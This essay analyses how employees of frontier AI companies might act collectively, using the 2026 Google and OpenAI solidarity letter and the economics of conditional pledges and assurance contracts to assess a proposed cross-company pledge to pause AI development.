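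The letter's organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They checked that every signer worked at one of the two companies but let people keep their names off the public list. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that about half of the first 450 or so signers gave their names. Verification matters because readers learn little from the total if they suspect that outsiders signed. Anonymity probably attracted more signers, but it meant that a Google engineer could see that hundreds of colleagues agreed without knowing whether any of them worked closely with him or her.

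The list grew quickly. Axios counted just over 200 names on the evening of 26 February. Two days later there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and by 10 March the total was nearly 900. But a verified list can show that support is small as well as that it exists, and executives and Pentagon officials could read the same figures. The 28 February count was about 0.3 per cent of the nearly 200,000 people at Google's parent company and 1 per cent of the somewhat under 10,000 at OpenAI.

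At first OpenAI seemed to be doing what the signers wanted. Altman told staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But Nolan reports that hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google reached its own deal in April.

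The letter therefore showed where hundreds of employees stood, but executives were the ones negotiating with the Pentagon, and they could still undercut each other. The letter also didn't commit its signers to any action, so an executive could learn from it that 93 people at OpenAI objected, but not whether any of them would stop work. Staff also need to know about a negotiation while it is happening to take a common position on it, and a Google researcher told Fortune that the company's April deal felt as if it had been done "in the dark".

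The letter may still have helped people at the two companies act together afterwards. Some of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed the March court brief supporting Anthropic. They might have filed it without the letter, since the government's action against Anthropic alarmed many people in the industry.

### What a condition does to the decision

In the earlier example, 50 of 100 researchers had to stop work to win a safety policy. Anyone who joined an ordinary walkout bore the cost c even if too few others followed. With a conditional pledge that takes effect at 50 names, a researcher bears c only if at least 49 of the other 99 also pledge. As in the walkout, a researcher's pledge changes the outcome when exactly 49 others join.

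Leaving out any private reward, an ordinary walkout is worth joining only if B/c is above 1/P(exactly w − 1 others join). A conditional pledge is worth making if:

P(exactly w − 1 others pledge) × B > P(at least w − 1 others pledge) × c

Rearranging this shows how large B must be compared with c:

B/c > P(at least w − 1 others pledge) / P(exactly w − 1 others pledge)

If each of 99 colleagues has a 40 per cent chance of taking part, the chance that exactly 49 do is 1.292 per cent, and the chance that at least 49 do is 3.485 per cent. The benefit must therefore be 77.4 times the cost to justify joining the walkout, but only 2.70 times the cost to justify the pledge.

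The researchers in the example value the policy at $200,000 and expect a cost of $8,000, so B is 25 times c. Joining the walkout would leave each of them about $5,400 worse off on average. Pledging would leave them about $2,300 better off, because they would almost certainly never have to act on the pledge, and would do so only if the walkout had enough people.

How much the condition helps depends on what people expect of each other:

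| Chance that each colleague takes part | B/c needed for a walkout | B/c needed for a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46,000 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 77.4 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 116 | 115 |

When people are pessimistic, the condition removes nearly all the risk. In the ordinary walkout, support collapsed if the researchers put each other's chance of joining below 43.6 per cent. With a pledge, signing is worthwhile at any expected level of support above zero, up to about 56 per cent, where the walkout has a 90 per cent chance of going ahead. If the policy were valued at only $50,000, too little to sustain an ordinary walkout, a pledge would still have about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 50 names.

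At 60 per cent the condition makes almost no difference. The action will probably succeed with or without any particular researcher, so each is tempted to let the others do it, and a pledge doesn't remove that temptation because it only protects people from acting in vain.

Organisers could remove that temptation by making the pledge binding only if all 100 researchers signed. Nobody could then enjoy the policy without taking part, and anyone for whom B exceeded c would have a reason to pledge. But one person who disagreed or was on holiday could block it. Even if each researcher were 99 per cent likely to sign, the chance of getting all 100 would be only 37 per cent.

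### Paying people when the target is missed

In economics, an assurance contract is a promise to contribute only if enough others do. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. Someone who helps while the others stay home loses 100. If everyone helps, each person gains 900, but someone who stays home while the others build the dike gains 950.

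The mayor can announce that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. Nobody then loses 100 by helping with a project that fails, although staying at home while others build is still worth 50 more than helping. If the mayor says work will start only if everyone comes, that advantage disappears too. But people who expect their neighbours to stay at home have no reason to come, so the plan can fail because everyone expects it to.

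Tabarrok's answer is to pay people for having agreed if the plan fails. In what he calls a dominant assurance contract, an organiser promises each person who signs a sum F if too few others do. In the researchers' case, the gain from pledging becomes:

P(exactly w − 1 others) × B − P(at least w − 1 others) × c + P(fewer than w − 1 others) × F

With F at $500, a researcher who is sure that the pledge will fail gains $500 by signing it, so it can't be stable for everyone to stay out. If the contract also requires everyone's signature, signing is the best choice whatever the others do, which is why Tabarrok calls it dominant. If only 50 of the 100 researchers must sign, a researcher who is sure that 50 others will sign does better by not signing.

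The organiser would owe at most $24,500, if the pledge fell one name short, and nothing if it succeeded. This is far less than the $250,000 a week needed for a strike fund for 50 people. But a bonus would also attract people who expect the pledge to fail and do not intend to stop work. If enough of them signed, they could trigger a walkout they would not join. The payments would also create a financial record of who had signed, which is dangerous if the list is meant to be secret.

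The theory is less encouraging when organisers don't know how much people value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and an entrepreneur chooses the most profitable terms. In a large group the contract then succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money under realistic conditions, on the grounds that it is hard to find many people who value a good above some known minimum.

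### Experiments with refunds and bonuses

*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes et al., 1986) reports experiments that separated the fear of contributing in vain from the wish to free ride. Each member of a seven-person group received $5, and everyone received a further $10 if enough members gave up their $5. A promise to refund the $5 if too few members gave it up increased contributions only modestly. A rule that everyone had to pay if enough members contributed increased them much more. Free riding was therefore the larger obstacle in these groups, and a conditional pledge does not remove the incentive to free ride.

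Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested what a bonus adds to a refund. They put students in groups of ten and gave them two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a shared project. Projects were worth 600 to the group on average, and every one was worth more than it cost. Students could see the total rising and got their money back if it fell short of 300.

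| If the group missed the target | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus on money offered in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two kinds of bonus was not statistically significant, but both did better than a refund alone. With only a refund, more than half of these worthwhile projects failed. In the failed projects, 22 per cent of students offered nothing, compared with about 8 per cent when there was a bonus.

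Groups without a bonus rarely recovered from a slow start. Students who saw little money come in early were less likely to give later, even though the refund meant they risked nothing. Cason and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's advice to ask the people who are sure to give first, then show the list to those who might. An organiser collecting pledges at an AI company would do well to get them from the most committed colleagues before publishing any total.

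A later experiment by the same three economists is closer to a pledge, because each person could only say yes or no. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes how participants decided whether to sell an asset to a buyer. Sales went through only if enough owners agreed, but those who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, groups offered a bonus for failed deals reached the required number nearly twice as often as groups without one.

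These results come from people who stood to gain or lose small sums. Software collected whatever they had promised, so nobody could back out, and no employer was watching. The results suggest that organisers should not expect a condition alone to produce agreement, but they can't show how many researchers would keep a promise if they might lose their jobs for it.

### The proposal for a pledge across companies

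*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published in May 2026, sets out a detailed plan for AI researchers. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company sign. The plan leaves K and N open. The companies would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The last option may be riskier than it looks in the United States, because labour law there generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work but refuse some of their duties.

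Organisers would first survey researchers to find out what version of the pledge they might accept. If there was enough interest, they would build a secure website, check each signer's identity and employer, and keep the names secret until every company reached N. Until then, the site would show a running total for each company under a label such as "Org. A".

The inspiration was a moratorium on mirror life, in which synthetic biologists agreed to stop working towards organisms built from mirror-image molecules because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Few companies were competing over that research, whereas AI researchers would be interrupting their employers' main business.

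By early December 2026 nobody appeared to have launched either the survey or the website. The author had said from the start that they could not lead the project, and was looking for someone else to do so. The closest thing to the project that autumn was a walkout that Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* advertised for 20 October, but it was open to the general public and did not require a minimum number of AI researchers.

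### Leaks and false names

A pledge is supposed to be free unless it takes effect, but a secret list can leak. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a leak, and exposure would harm a signer's career by $70,000 on average, signing has an expected cost of $1,400 even if the pledge never takes effect. The researchers in the example would then sign only if they put each other's chance of signing above about 39 per cent, whereas without the risk of a leak there was no minimum. A small cost of signing, such as the walk to the town hall in Tabarrok's example, therefore brings back most of the problem that the condition was meant to solve. A bonus of $1,500 could outweigh the expected cost of a leak, but paying it would create a financial record.

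Checking identities makes a leak more likely. Any confirmation message the website sends to a work address passes through the employer's servers. The author doubts that anyone can verify a work email address without some risk. We Will Not Be Divided shows that outside organisers can verify hundreds of people, but a list of critics is less valuable to an employer than a list of people who have promised to stop work.

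Not checking employment would be worse, because if five of the first 50 names belonged to outsiders, the pledge would take effect and only 45 people would walk out, each bearing c for a stoppage that was bound to fail. Checking also doesn't show whether an employee is sincere. A manager who wanted to discredit the campaign could ask loyal staff to sign so that the pledge took effect too early.

### Backing out

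Signers can also change their minds. The proposal would let people withdraw before the pledge takes effect, which is necessary because some will move to another company or lose their savings. But signers who can watch the totals could withdraw just as the pledge is about to bind them. Requiring two weeks' notice to withdraw would make that harder.

Once the organisers announce that every company has reached N, each signer has to decide again whether to stop work, this time with something real to lose. A court is unlikely to order anyone to walk out. If a stoppage needs 50 people and each signer has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the promise, 50 signatures will almost certainly be too few. With 70, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least 50 will walk out. The organisers should therefore set N well above the success threshold, w. Publishing the names when they make the announcement,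 as the proposal suggests, would also make it embarrassing for signers to stay at work.

For DeepMind's London staff, a union strike ballot could serve some of the same purpose as a conditional pledge. Members vote in secret, and the union calls a strike only if enough of them support it. People who voted yes can still go to work, and the ballot covers only one employer, but the procedure already exists and comes with legal protection.

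### What managers would see

Executives could see the running totals as easily as their staff could. They might offer concessions before the pledge took effect, which would be a success for the signers. They might equally threaten to fire anyone who takes part, or start hiring replacements.

Labelling the companies with letters gives employees some protection but also hides how many of their own colleagues have signed, which is what they most need to know. An engineer who sees that Org. C has 125 names and Org. F has none can't tell which is their own employer. The organisers could tell each signer privately, but then nobody would know what their colleagues had been told, which is the problem on Chwe's bus. Publishing a company's real name once its total passed some safe minimum, such as 50, would be a reasonable compromise.

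The author argues that the totals would be useful even if the pledge never took effect, because they would show how many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice. This seems right if the totals are large. The author adds that a failed pledge would strengthen the case for government action by showing that the industry will not restrain itself. But officials could just as easily conclude from a short list of signatories that researchers are not very worried.

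### Choosing N

Requiring the same number at every company gives the least interested workforce a veto. If each of the seven had an even chance of reaching N, independently of the others, all seven would reach it less than 1 per cent of the time. Shared worries would raise that figure, since an alarming incident could prompt staff at all seven to sign at once. With the same independent, even chances, a pledge that needed any four of the seven would succeed half the time, but it might leave three companies racing ahead.

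The number of employees who signed the July statement on pacing AI varied widely between companies. Hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but only 62 Meta employees were on the early list, and thezvi describes xAI as conspicuously missing. Two of the five American companies would not have reached an N of 100, even for a statement that asked nobody to stop work.

A smaller N would be easier to reach but might not accomplish much. If all of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees contributed equally to progress, 100 of them stopping work for three months would set the company back by less than two days. The same number could cause a far longer delay if they included most of the people who know how to train its next model. It would make more sense to set a separate target for each company, counting only staff whose absence would delay a model.

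Such targets would need regular revision as AI takes over more of the work. One reader of the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but accepted that a walkout may not be able to have a major impact for much longer. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* argued that researchers have little time left to use their power if AI may soon improve itself.

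### The Chinese companies

The hardest choice is whether to include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their staff could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal, and China does not allow trade unions independent of the official federation. They might also doubt that a website run from abroad could keep their names secret. Including the two companies could therefore prevent the pledge from ever taking effect, however many Americans sign.

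Leaving them out would make it easier to reach the target but might put off people who fear handing the lead to China. How much that matters depends on K. The reader who raised the point about computing power estimated in May that the developers they considered untrustworthy, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind the leaders. They concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. If a rival three months behind keeps working at the same pace, a two-month pause leaves it one month behind, and a year-long pause puts it nine months ahead.

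Organisers could account for this with two pledges. Staff at the American companies might promise to stop for a month or two whatever happens in China, and for longer only if enough people at Alibaba and DeepSeek made the same promise.
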